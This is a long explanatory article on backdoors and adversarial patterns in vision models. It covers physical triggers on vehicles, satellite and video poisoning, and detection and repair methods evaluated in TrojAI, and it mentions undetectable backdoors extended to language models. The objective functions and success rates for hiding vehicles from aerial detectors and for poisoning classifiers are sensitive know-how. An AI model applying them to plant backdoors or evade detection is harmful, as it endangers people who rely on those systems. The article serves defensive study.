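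A dishonest person could take someone else's model, search for 100 pictures that it labels oddly and present them as proof of ownership. To prevent this, the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment beforehand, which fixes the pictures and labels without revealing them. The owner reveals them only to a judge or another trusted party, because once the pictures are public, a thief can retrain the model to label them differently. The owner can prepare several sets and reveal one at a time, but training the model on too many sets reduces its accuracy.

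Thieves may also fine-tune a stolen model, which could erase the mark. Adi and colleagues tried four kinds of fine-tuning, with as much data and as many rounds as in the original training. When the owner had included the secret pictures from the start of training, the model still gave their assigned labels about as often as before. But one of the four methods removed much of the mark from the CIFAR-100 classifier when the owner had added the pictures to a finished model.

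This backdoor is much narrower than an attacker's because it responds to 100 particular pictures, not to a mark that someone can add to any photograph. It therefore cannot make the model label trucks as buses. But both backdoors depend on a response that is hard to remove. Adi and colleagues prove that a sufficiently persistent backdoor, combined with a cryptographic commitment, gives a secure ownership mark. A tool that reliably removed malicious backdoors might therefore erase ownership marks too.

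Ngo and colleagues use their signature-checking program as the ownership mark. The program runs separately from the network, so fine-tuning or other changes to the network's weights do not affect it. But the mark helps only against a thief who leaves the program in place, and a rival could still train a new model to imitate the original's answers.

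## Triggers seen through cameras, from satellites and in video

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker added the mark to an image file, and the model received the pixels unchanged. An attacker who wants a drone to misread a truck usually can't access the drone's files and can only change the scene, for example by painting the truck. The mark then has to survive distortion from the air, the lens, the sensor and often compression.

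### What gets lost between the scene and the model

Resolution limits these triggers the most. In a satellite picture with 30 cm per pixel, each pixel records the average light from a square of ground 30 cm wide. A one-metre mark is about three pixels across and covers about 11 pixels, which can show a blob of colour but not the thousands of small changes that make up a learned watermark.

Averaging also weakens the contrast. Suppose the mark is a checkerboard of 10 cm squares, black (0) and white (255), so each pixel covers nine squares. If squares and pixels line up, a pixel contains five squares of one colour and four of the other, and its value is 142 or 113. The contrast shrinks from 255 steps to about 28, and further if they don't line up.

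For a camera pointing straight down, the width of ground that one pixel covers is

distance × width of a sensor pixel / focal length

When a drone camera has a 24 mm lens and sensor pixels 0.004 mm wide, each pixel covers 1 cm of ground from 60 metres up and 50 cm from 3 km. A one-metre mark is therefore 100 pixels across in the image from the lower height and two pixels across in the image from the higher one.

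Other losses depend on the conditions. A mark flat on the ground appears at half its true length to a camera 30 degrees above the horizon. A truck moving at 20 metres per second travels 4 cm during an exposure of 1/500 of a second. That blurs fine detail at 1 cm per pixel but hardly matters at 30 cm per pixel. Shade and haze reduce contrast, printers can't reproduce every colour, and video compression discards much of the remaining detail.

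An attacker can prepare for this damage by simulating it while computing the pattern, as StegaStamp did for photographed prints. The patterns that survive tend to be large and bold, so people can see them, but they need not look suspicious. The military patch in IARPA's example would look normal on a uniform.

### Changing the picture after capture

An attacker who can alter an image after it is captured avoids all of these losses except those from later processing, such as compression. An invisible watermark can then reach the model intact. But the attacker needs access to the camera, its data link or the stored images.

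*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* is a study of military vehicles from the Dutch research organisation TNO. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf added one faint pattern to every frame of recorded video and put nothing on the vehicles themselves. The pattern is an adversarial example, not a backdoor.

The videos showed nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a self-propelled gun and a pickup truck, each driving in a circle between 1,000 and 4,500 metres from the camera. The team had trained the detector, a version of the widely used 2018 design YOLOv3, on the same collection. The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The team measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones.

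A pattern computed only on vehicles at 1,500 metres cut the detector's average score at the other distances from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, and the same pattern with its pixels shuffled lowered the score by only 16%. The detector was already poor at long range, scoring 0.10 at 4,500 metres, so the pattern could not lower that score much further.

The team then computed patterns on two vehicles, an infantry fighting vehicle and an SUV, and tested them on the other seven. The table shows how much each pattern reduced the detector's score.

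| Pattern computed on | Daytime infrared | Night-time infrared | Visible light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime infrared | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Night-time infrared | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light | 7% | 2% | 75% |

The pattern transferred well to new vehicles but poorly to other recording conditions. Van Lier and colleagues conclude that the attack fails on a different camera, but they trained a separate detector for each kind of recording, so testing the pattern on another kind changed both the detector and the images. Either change could explain the weaker results.

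### Printed and re-photographed triggers

The noise trigger from *Invisible Poison* worked 97% of the time in digital tests at a 1% poison rate. When Ning and colleagues displayed marked pictures on a monitor, photographed the screen and gave the photographs to the model, the success rate fell to 6%. It stayed below 9% at every poison rate they tried, which is no better than guessing among the model's ten classes.

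They got around this by planting the backdoor with noise and activating it with a different, visible pattern. A network computed the visible pattern, which has bold shapes but produces much the same internal features as the noise. As it did so, a program cropped and compressed the pattern to imitate the losses from printers and cameras. The training pictures contain only the noise, and the visible pattern appears only when the attacker uses the backdoor.

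The table gives the results for printed triggers at a 1% poison rate. The pictures were 224 pixels wide.

| Width of the noise in training | Width of the printed trigger | Share of the picture it covers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 224 pixels | 100% | 95.8% |
| 88 | 88 | 15% | 84.4% |
| 112 | 44 | 4% | 89.6% |
| 44 | 44 | 4% | 20.6% |
| 88 | 22 | 1% | 80.2% |
| 22 | 22 | 1% | 6.5% |

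The smallest printed trigger worked 80% of the time when the training pictures contained a larger patch of noise, and almost never when they did not. Small triggers therefore failed mainly because the model had not learned them properly, rather than because of the camera.

This test covers the losses from printing and photographing a picture that already contains the trigger, but not what happens when the trigger is on a real truck that turns, moves into shade and drives away. The trigger would also have to be large to work from above. At 30 cm per pixel, a trigger 22 pixels across would measure 6.6 metres, more than twice the width of a truck.

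### Patches on and around cars

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested patterns on real cars outdoors. The patterns were adversarial examples, computed with full access to a YOLOv3 detector. According to *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), most earlier studies of patches against aerial detectors had pasted the patches into images and not tested them physically.

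The program adjusted the patch to minimise

highest objectness score + 0.01 × unprintable colour + 2.5 × roughness

The objectness score is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object. The second term penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and the third penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. In each round, the program also randomly varied the patch's size, angle, brightness and contrast.

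The team tried two designs. One was a sheet, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, on the car's roof. The other was three strips on the ground, each 3.2 metres long and 20 cm wide, that formed three sides of a rectangle. A driver could park inside it without altering the car. The team filmed a side street from a building at a height of 40 metres, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The table shows how far the average objectness score fell compared with footage of the same car without a patch.

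| Car and place | Roof, parked in sun | Roof, parked in shade | Roof, moving | Strips, parked in sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, side street | 74.9% | 74.5% | 65.7% | 57.1% |
| White, side street | 71.5% | 80.3% | 71.4% | 25.2% |
| Grey, car park | 49.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| White, car park | 25.4% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Blue, car park | not tested | 79.2% | not tested | not tested |

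These differences determine whether the attack works. If a car normally scores 0.9 and users ignore boxes below 0.5, a 75% loss lowers the score to about 0.23 and the car disappears from the results. A 25% loss lowers it only to about 0.68, so the car still appears.

The outdoor test did not include a random pattern as a control. Any colourful sheet on a roof makes a car look less like a car, and in the digital tests, patches of random colours cut the scores by 29% in the side street and 51% in the car park. The white car's 25% loss in the car park is therefore no evidence that the computed pattern helped. The losses of 70% or more in the side street are much harder to explain without it.

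In a June 2026 follow-up, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee repeated the digital part with the same type of detector. They found that roof patches cut the scores by 73% and strips by 86%, close to the original 71% and 81%. Their table of physical results reproduces the figures Du and colleagues published, so it is not a second outdoor test. They acknowledge that the results may not hold for other detectors.

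In both studies, the strips worked better than the roof patch in digital tests but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on exact placement, which a program can guarantee but a driver can't, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. The outdoor comparison used two cars, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Woo and Lee also measured mean average precision, which was 56% without patches, 20% with random roof patches and 6% with computed ones. A random pattern accounts for 36 of the 50 percentage points lost. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed patterns, but the objectness scores support that better than mean average precision does.

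Their conclusion about weather also depends on the measure. Both teams found that simulating rain, fog and snow while computing the patch made it less effective at lowering objectness scores. Yet in all six of Woo and Lee's comparisons, patches computed with simulated weather lowered precision more, for example to 4.1% instead of 6.0% for roof patches on ordinary pictures. An attacker who wants cars to go undetected might well benefit from simulating weather.

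Du and colleagues present their results as a warning about satellite imagery, but at 30 cm per pixel, the roof patch would cover only about four by three pixels in a satellite picture. Their camera recorded far more detail, although the detector may not have used all of it. In Woo and Lee's version, the software first shrinks every picture to 256 by 256 pixels.

The strips might keep some of their effect when detail is lost. When Woo and Lee increased the penalty for roughness until the strips were almost a single colour, the strips still cut the scores by 47%, compared with 81% for the best setting and 21% for random strips. With no penalty, they cut the scores by only 33%, probably because the pattern then relied on detail that resizing destroys.

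A patch large enough for a satellite to record may also be easy to find. Van Etten, in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, pasted ten published patches into satellite images and trained a detector to find them. The work comes from In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. On 1,029 test images, the detector scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. But it had been trained on the same ten patches, so the result doesn't show that it would recognise a new one.

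### Backdoors in models for satellite images

The main backdoor experiments on satellite images add the trigger to the image file rather than placing it on the ground. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, credit Brewer, Lin and Runfola with the first such experiment, which used a 25-by-25-pixel white square. Brewer and colleagues found that the attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100%, depending strongly on which classes the attacker wanted the model to confuse.

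At 30 cm per pixel, the square would be 7.5 metres wide, about the size of a small flat roof. Someone could build or paint that, but ordinary white roofs might then set off the backdoor by accident. Dräger and colleagues repeated the attack with the square always in the top left corner of the image. A person on the ground cannot choose where a roof will appear in a satellite picture, so a practical attack would have to work with the square in any position.

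Their own trigger is much harder to notice. The program applies the wavelet transform to the satellite picture and to a trigger picture, and blends only their coarse layers:

new coarse layer = 0.6 × picture's coarse layer + 0.4 × trigger's coarse layer

The satellite picture keeps all its own detail, so roads and buildings stay sharp while the colours and brightness shift slightly. One trigger picture was the average of ten images from different classes. Another, made from slices of such images, worked better on these classifiers but left faint horizontal bands.

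The team altered 30% of the training pictures and moved each label one place down the list, so that "agricultural" became "airplane". They tested the attack on UCM, which contains aerial photographs at 30 cm per pixel, and on AID, which contains Google Earth images at 50 cm to 8 metres per pixel. The table shows the results for one network, ResNet-18.

| Trigger | Success, UCM | Clean accuracy, UCM | Success, AID | Clean accuracy, AID |
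|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.7% | – | 94.7% |
| White square | 45.1% | 83.7% | 93.6% | 93.1% |
| Wavelet, averaged images | 73.3% | 92.2% | 96.2% | 91.7% |
| Wavelet, slices | 88.8% | 93.8% | 97.6% | 93.6% |

The success rates include any wrong label, even the few per cent of errors the model would make anyway. The 30% poison rate is also much higher than the 1% or less used in many other attacks. The gap between UCM and AID may come from the number of altered examples, because 30% is about 15 pictures per class in UCM and 50 in AID.

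Dräger and colleagues also attacked models that label every pixel, for example as road, building or water. The trigger made from averaged images caused four such models to mislabel 85% to 90% of the pixels in aerial pictures of one town and satellite pictures of another. In some pictures, the models labelled water as "railway". With the white square, they mislabelled only 9% to 42% of the pixels, and the lower figures are probably little more than ordinary errors. These models classify each pixel largely by its surroundings, so a square in one corner has little effect on the rest of the picture.

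This kind of trigger can work without fine detail. In one test on AID, the team blended in only a very coarse layer, in which each number describes an area about 32 pixels wide. The attack succeeded 96.5% of the time, although clean accuracy dropped to 80%. On UCM, the same setting succeeded only 34% of the time. A trigger this coarse should withstand blur and low resolution well, but the team did not test that.

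The wavelet trigger still has to be added to the image file, because it changes the colour of the whole picture. A UCM picture covers an area 77 metres across, and nobody could tint that much ground unnoticed. An attacker would need access to the images somewhere between the sensor and the model.

### Actions as video triggers

A video model can respond to changes over time as well as to patterns within a frame. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) first tried an existing clean-label attack on images, altering 30% of the examples of one class and using a trigger that covered 1% of the picture.

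| Data | Number of classes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 78.2% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 43.7% |
| Larger photographs (VOC 2012) | 10 | 25.2% |
| Videos of human actions (UCF-101) | 10 | 47.2% |
| Videos of human actions (UCF-101) | 101 | 1.1% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that image attacks work far less well on videos. Judging by their figures, the number of classes seems to matter at least as much as the change from images to video, because with ten classes the attack did better on videos than on the larger photographs. With 101 classes, an attacker who alters 30% of one class alters only about 0.3% of the training set.

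Their own attack raised the success rate on all 101 classes from 1.1% to 82.2%. They first trained a clean model and computed a small patch that pushed its answers on many videos towards the target class. They then added faint adversarial noise to some videos of that class and pasted the patch into the corner. The noise made the real action harder to recognise, so a model trained on these videos was more likely to learn the patch.

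This is a backdoor, but its trigger is also an adversarial pattern, so part of the effect may not depend on the poisoning. The attacker also needs to know the design of the victim's model and have access to the training data. The team pasted the patch into the video files, so the 82.2% doesn't measure how well the attack works when someone wears the patch or holds it up to a camera.

### Brightness and colour over time

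A trigger that changes the average brightness of whole frames avoids the problem of resolution. If each pixel has random noise with a standard deviation of 5 brightness steps, the average of a million pixels has noise of only 0.005 steps, so even a tiny change in the average is detectable. Rotating the frame or recording it at a lower resolution barely affects that average.

In *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022) used this idea against face recognition. Before a face recognition system checks who someone is, a separate model detects whether the camera is filming a live person or a recording on a screen. The backdoor makes that model classify a recording as live.

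In frame number j, the attacker multiplies every blue value by

(1 − Δ) + Δ cos(2π(j − 1)/T)

where Δ sets the strength of the trigger and T is the number of frames in one cycle. With Δ = 0.07 and T = 2, a blue value of 100 alternates between 100 and 86. The team chose blue because people are less sensitive to it than to red or green, and judged the change imperceptible at this strength.

This is another clean-label attack. The attacker marks only videos of live people and picks those that are hardest to classify, so that the model is more likely to learn the trigger. The mark can be faint in the training data, where someone might inspect it, and stronger when the attacker uses the backdoor. Guo and colleagues report that the attack worked on several models and datasets without harming the models' performance on normal videos.

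An earlier version of the attack changed the overall brightness instead of the blue. *Backdoors in Artificial Intelligence* (Kallas, 2025), a talk by one of the attack's designers, describes tests on 1,300 clips, including tests of resistance to real-life changes. According to Guo and colleagues, the brightness changes can survive being shown on a screen and filmed again. But without false labels, the earlier attack needed to alter more than half of the live training videos and use a very visible flicker.

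These attacks fall between editing a file and changing a scene, because the attacker can edit a video freely but then has to play it to someone else's camera. This suits attacks on face recognition systems, where the screen fills most of the camera's view. A drone filming a sunlit road is a much harder target, because a flashing lamp would change only a small part of the frame and the attacker can't make the daylight flicker.

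Another weakness is that the trigger must have the same period in use as in training, as Guo and colleagues note. At 25 frames per second, a cycle of 2.8 frames repeats about nine times a second. If a camera records the screen at 30 frames per second, the same cycle lasts about 3.4 frames, and the model may no longer respond to it.

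## Finding and disabling hidden triggers

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training pictures, in the finished model, or in the pictures the model receives once it is in use. They can also try to repair a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor. The choice depends mostly on what the defender has access to. A developer has the training data, but a buyer often gets only the model's files, and the user of an online service may see only its answers.

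### Searching the training data

Marked trucks labelled "bus" often differ from real buses in the features a model computes, even when people can't see the mark. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) describes how to use this difference to remove marked pictures. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, records its features for every picture labelled "bus", and finds the direction in which these features vary most. Each picture's score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction. The developer discards the highest-scoring pictures and retrains the model on the rest.

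Suppose the class has 5,000 real buses and 500 marked trucks, 10 units apart along this direction, and pictures within each group vary by about 1 unit. The average lies 0.91 units from the centre of the buses, so a typical bus scores 0.91² + 1² ≈ 1.8 and a typical marked truck scores 9.09² + 1² ≈ 84. If the gap were only 2 units, the typical scores would be 1.0 and 4.3, and many buses would score higher than many trucks. The developer also has to guess how many pictures to discard, and will discard some unusual but harmless ones, such as buses at night.

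Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, searched for outliers in the training data of models that learn from captioned pictures. Poisoned pictures had far fewer close neighbours in the model's features than clean ones, and standard outlier detectors found them easily. The team could clean a collection of about three million web pictures in 15 minutes on four graphics processors. They also found that the collection contained an accidental trigger, and that a popular open model had already learned it.

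The other safeguard is to record where data came from. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend combining filters for poisoned content with auditable records of the data a developer used and its source. If a source later proves dishonest, the developer can use these records to remove everything that came from it, although they don't show that a picture is harmless.

Large image collections are hard to secure this way because many are only lists of web addresses. Someone who buys an expired domain can replace the pictures after the list is published. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of one such collection for $60. Publishing a checksum for each picture would expose the swap, but it would also lead to the rejection of pictures that a website had only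 resized.

### Reading the weights

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the model's numbers, without giving the model any pictures. It is ordinary classification with models in place of photographs:

1. The defender collects many models of similar design, some clean and some with backdoors.
2. A program reduces each model's weights to a list of statistics, such as the mean, the spread and the largest value in each layer.
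3. The program trains a classifier to separate the two groups using these lists.
4. The classifier scores the suspect model.

The hard part is getting enough example models. After that, each check is quick.

Neurons can also appear in any order without changing a network's answers, so the same weight may be in different positions in two models. One team in IARPA's programme therefore sorted the weights in each layer by size. Reese and colleagues report the results as AUC, here the chance that a backdoored model scores higher than a clean one. For digit classifiers trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.87. But many developers fine-tune models from a shared starting point, which keeps the neurons aligned. Sorting then destroys useful information, and it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one group of these models.

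The same team trained 400 small classifiers of clothing pictures, using a checkerboard and a watermark as triggers. With sorted weights, the detector reached an AUC above 0.95 after training on only 20 models. It reached up to 0.99 even when it was trained on models with one trigger and tested on models with the other. Defenders can therefore use the method without guessing what the trigger looks like. However, these networks had only three or five layers, and Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis tends to get worse as models grow.

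Another team's method needs no example models. If a trigger turns every class into "bus", the last layer must map a much wider range of features to "bus" than to any other class. The weights leading to that label therefore tend to have an unusually large sum, which a standard outlier test can detect. A trigger that turns only trucks into "bus" should increase the sum less.

### Reconstructing the trigger

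Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a hidden trigger from the model. For each label, a program searches for a small pattern that makes the model give that label to almost any picture. If a backdoor makes the model give one particular label, the pattern found for that label should be unusually small compared with the others.

The best-known version is *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). For the label "bus", it looks for a mask m and a pattern Δ that

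minimise Σ loss(f((1 − m)x + mΔ), "bus") + λ Σ m

The first sum runs over a set of clean pictures x, and f is the model. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel unchanged and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The second sum adds up the mask's values, so λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. The program starts from a random mask and pattern and improves both using the model's gradients, much as an attacker computes an adversarial example.

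The program repeats this for every label and compares the sizes of the masks. Suppose ten labels need masks of 88, 91, 93, 95, 97, 100, 102, 105, 110 and 20 pixels. The median is 96, and the median distance from it is 5.5. Multiplying 5.5 by 1.4826, a standard correction, gives a typical spread of 8.2. The 20-pixel mask is 76 pixels below the median, or 9.3 times the spread. The program flags any label whose mask is more than twice the spread below the median, so it flags this one.

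The search is slow. To find a trigger that turns only trucks into buses, a scanner has to search each pair of labels separately, and a model with 120 labels has 14,280 ordered pairs. K-Arm, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, cut scanning time by 62% to 99% by spending most of its time on labels whose masks are shrinking fast. Object detectors take even longer to scan because the scanner also has to consider many boxes. In a round of tests that allowed ten minutes per model, existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours. The same team's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds.

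Clean models can also have small patterns that force a label, the natural trojans described earlier. Another of the team's tools, Ex-Ray, checks whether a recovered pattern changes the same internal features that distinguish the two classes. If so, it treats the pattern as natural. Adding this check raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41%.

### How TrojAI tested the detectors

The programme, called TrojAI, gave outside teams a long series of blind tests. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Of these, 6,790 classified images and 918 detected objects. In each detection round, the teams received some labelled models to practise on and submitted their software in a sealed package. NIST ran the software on hidden models, using machines with no internet connection. For most rounds, the evaluators kept a further hidden set in case a team tuned its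 software to the test set through repeated submissions. They examined one round for such tuning and found no sign of it.

For trigger inversion, the table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list. For the weight analysis that sorts or aligns weights, it gives the best AUC among seven versions.

| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – |
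| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | – |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

Weight analysis depends heavily on the models being familiar, as the two rounds of object detection show. In August 2022, all the models had one of two designs and were trained on the same dataset. In February 2023, the designs and datasets varied more, and weight analysis did little better than guessing, while trigger inversion did almost as well as before.

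Few detectors worked well outside the round they were built for. The evaluators tested software from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds, and most of it did much worse, although one group's submissions became more general with each round. Adapting detectors to another field, such as from images to text, took substantial new work.

Detection accuracy also varied with the kind of model. In September 2022, the better detectors judged 87% of models with more than 15 classes correctly, but only 76% of those with fewer. In the August 2022 round, they were right about 67% of models with a trigger that changed an object's label and 89% of the others.

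The tests may also have been easier for detectors than real attacks would be, because the evaluators normally kept only models whose triggers worked reliably. They later tried the detectors on discarded models with weaker triggers. In a round on answering questions about text, the typical AUC fell by less than 0.05. In a round on language models, four detectors that had been perfect on strong triggers did worse, and one of them did no better than guessing. Nobody ran this test on image models. Such a test would be useful for watermark triggers, since ordinary handling such as cropping makes many of them unreliable.

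### Why a watermark escapes a search for a patch

*Neural Cleanse* penalises the total size of the mask. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an opaque patch of 20 by 20 has a mask size of 400. A faint watermark that shifts every pixel about 5% of the way towards black or white has a mask size of 0.05 × 50,176, or about 2,500. If the clean labels need masks of 2,000 to 3,000, only the patch is small enough to stand out. The search may still detect the watermark backdoor if it finds a smaller pattern that also triggers it. Wang and colleagues flagged a face-recognition model whose trigger was a visible watermark, though the recovered pattern looked quite different from the real one.

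The search also needs one fixed pattern that works on every picture, which ISSBA's marks on ImageNet did not provide.

Later tools strengthened the bias towards patches. TopoTrigger, by a team led by the research institute SRI, favours patterns made of few connected pieces. ODSCAN considers only polygons, which rules out whole-image patterns. Its designers argue that object detectors mostly deal with physical scenes, where an attacker can attach a patch but can't alter everything in view. This assumption is reasonable for a road camera, but not for stored images that an attacker can edit. ODSCAN's result of 0.93 therefore isn't evidence that it would find a watermark trigger.

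However, whole-image triggers can be easier to detect than local ones. In the September 2022 round, some backdoors responded to a colour filter over the whole picture and others to a coloured polygon. Detection accuracy was more than 20% lower for backdoored models without filter triggers. Reese and colleagues suggest that filters are poor at escaping detection because they are less subtle than local changes. Many of the detectors they analysed did not search for patches, which may also explain the result. A colour filter such as sepia is a much coarser change than a learned watermark, so the finding may not apply to watermarks.

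Some methods don't assume that the trigger is a patch. FeatureRE searches for triggers in the model's internal features as well as in the pixels. Its detection accuracy was 93% in tests that included WaNet, an attack that warps the whole picture almost imperceptibly. UNICORN also searches for a way to transform the picture, for example into frequencies, so that the trigger becomes a simple replacement of values. Across eight kinds of attack, the triggers it recovered worked 95.6% of the time. That figure measures how well UNICORN reconstructs triggers in backdoored models and doesn't cover how often it wrongly flags clean ones.

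### What an alarm is worth

Backdoored models made up about half of TrojAI's collection, but they are presumably much rarer among the models an organisation would buy or download. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models with a false positive rate of 5%. Among 100,000 models,

backdoored: 100 × 0.90 = 90 correct alarms

clean: 99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995 false alarms

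Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or about 2%, are correct. In a test where half the models had backdoors, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

Even this example is optimistic. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, its detector has an AUC of 0.98. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUC of 0.93 that caught 90% of the backdoored models would also flag about 21% of the clean ones, and only about one alarm in 230 would be correct.

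A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, both detectors would flag 81 backdoored models and about 250 clean ones, so about a quarter of the models flagged twice would be backdoored. But the programme's evaluators found clean models that half or more of the best detectors wrongly flagged, so in practice the mistakes overlap. An analyst can learn more from trigger inversion than from a second score, because inversion produces a pattern to try on new pictures, while weight analysis gives only a probability.

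Ten backdoored models and 94,905 clean ones pass the first test, so passing lowers the risk that a model is backdoored from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. This may be the most useful result for a buyer who can accept rejecting 5% of good models.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better engineering could improve all of these figures, but there is a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that an attacker can build backdoors for which every efficient detector D satisfies

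|P(D flags the backdoored model) − P(D flags the clean model)| ≤ negl(n)

Here n is the length of the attacker's secret key, and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. The two probabilities are the detection rate and the false positive rate. A detector that catches 90% of these backdoors must therefore flag almost 90% of clean models.

One of their two constructions can give any classifier a hidden signature check like the one in the program by Ngo and colleagues. No efficient test that only submits inputs can detect the check, but reading the code might reveal it.

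The other construction survives inspection of all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network whose hidden layer computes many values of the form

cos(2π(g · x + b))

where x is the input and the weights g and the offset b are random. Training adjusts only the layer after this one. A dishonest trainer picks a secret pattern s and draws each g so that g · s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and can reverse the final answer. Like a spread-spectrum watermark, s is spread over the whole input. To distinguish these weights from honest random ones, a defender would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard even for quantum computers.

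The theorem shows that some backdoors are undetectable, not all of them. This stronger construction covers simple networks with a random hidden layer, not the deep classifiers that TrojAI tested. The attacker must also control how the random weights are drawn, which someone who only slips marked pictures into a dataset cannot do. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) later extended the result to deep networks. In that paper, the attacker delivers the model in cryptographically scrambled form, which a cautious buyer could refuse.

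For a buyer, the practical lesson is that passing every test can't prove that an untrusted supplier's model is clean.

### Checking and cleaning the inputs

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can try to keep the trigger from working. One approach is to reject suspicious pictures, which a method called STRIP identifies by mixing each incoming picture with many others. The model's answers for a clean picture of a truck should vary with the pictures mixed in, but if the picture contains a strong trigger, the model keeps answering "bus". A faint watermark may escape detection, because mixing two pictures half and half also halves the strength of the mark.

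Purification instead changes every picture before the model receives it. It uses the same tools as watermark removal, including blurring and redrawing the picture with a generative model. In one TrojAI round, a team from Boston University blurred pictures or removed their highest frequencies, reasoning that triggers consist mainly of fine detail. Blurring sharply weakened the watermark triggers in the image-editing study. It should affect the satellite-image trigger much less, because Dräger and colleagues placed it in the coarse layer of the picture. Strong blurring also removes detail that the model needs.

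*REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to alter each picture heavily, changing its real features as well as any trigger, and assigns new meanings to the untrusted model's labels, so that "ship" might now mean "truck". The altered picture need not look like the original, because it only has to produce the right output under the new labels. The team tested the method against triggers that used blended pictures or slight warping, as well as patches, and reported low attack success with little loss of accuracy. The defender needs clean pictures and has to train a new transformation for each model.

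### Repairing the model

Repair methods try to remove the backdoor from the model itself.

**Fine-tuning** continues training on clean pictures. Used alone it is often too weak, because clean examples barely counteract a backdoor.

**Pruning** removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, because some of them may respond only to the trigger. Fine-pruning also retrains the model afterward to recover lost accuracy.

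**Distillation** trains a "student" model to imitate the suspect "teacher" on clean pictures. The student never sees the trigger, so ideally it learns only the normal behaviour. One version, which also matches the two models' attention, needs only 5% of the clean training data.

Two newer methods disrupt the model more deliberately. Selective Amnesia first retrains it on clean pictures with random labels to erase both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task. ETF-FT replaces the last layer with a fixed, symmetrical set of weights and retrains all the earlier layers. Neither method requires knowing what the trigger looks like, which should make them better suited to watermark triggers than a search for patches.

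TrojAI scored repairs by what it called fidelity:

fidelity = (reduction in attack success / original attack success) × (accuracy afterwards / accuracy before)

A repair can be scored by multiplying the fraction of attack success it removes by the fraction of accuracy it keeps. A repair that cuts attack success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that cuts attack success to 10% but keeps 80% of the original accuracy gets the same score, though a hospital and a photo app might prefer different repairs.

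The table compares pruning to PSMA, SRI's method for inspecting a model's internal activity as it processes each picture. PSMA can either reject the picture or correct the activity.

| Method | Remaining attack success | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejection | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correction | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

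Reese and colleagues give the last score as 0.94 elsewhere. PSMA had learned from 288 earlier models, half of them with patch triggers, and used 300 clean reference pictures. In another test, attack success rose from 18% to 29% when the reference pictures came from a different kind of scene. A trigger unlike those PSMA had learned from could cause a similar rise.

The pruning result for clean models is a reason not to repair every model as a precaution. If only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, repairing them all makes the other 999 worse for no benefit. Even the best method in the table left some triggers working. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem, because defenders can't be certain that nothing remains.

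### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

The undetectability theorem rules out reliable detection of certain backdoors, but not their removal. Goldwasser and colleagues described a defence that runs the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and combines the answers. This can work if the noise is large compared with the trigger, so a faint watermark is easier to disable this way than a bold patch.

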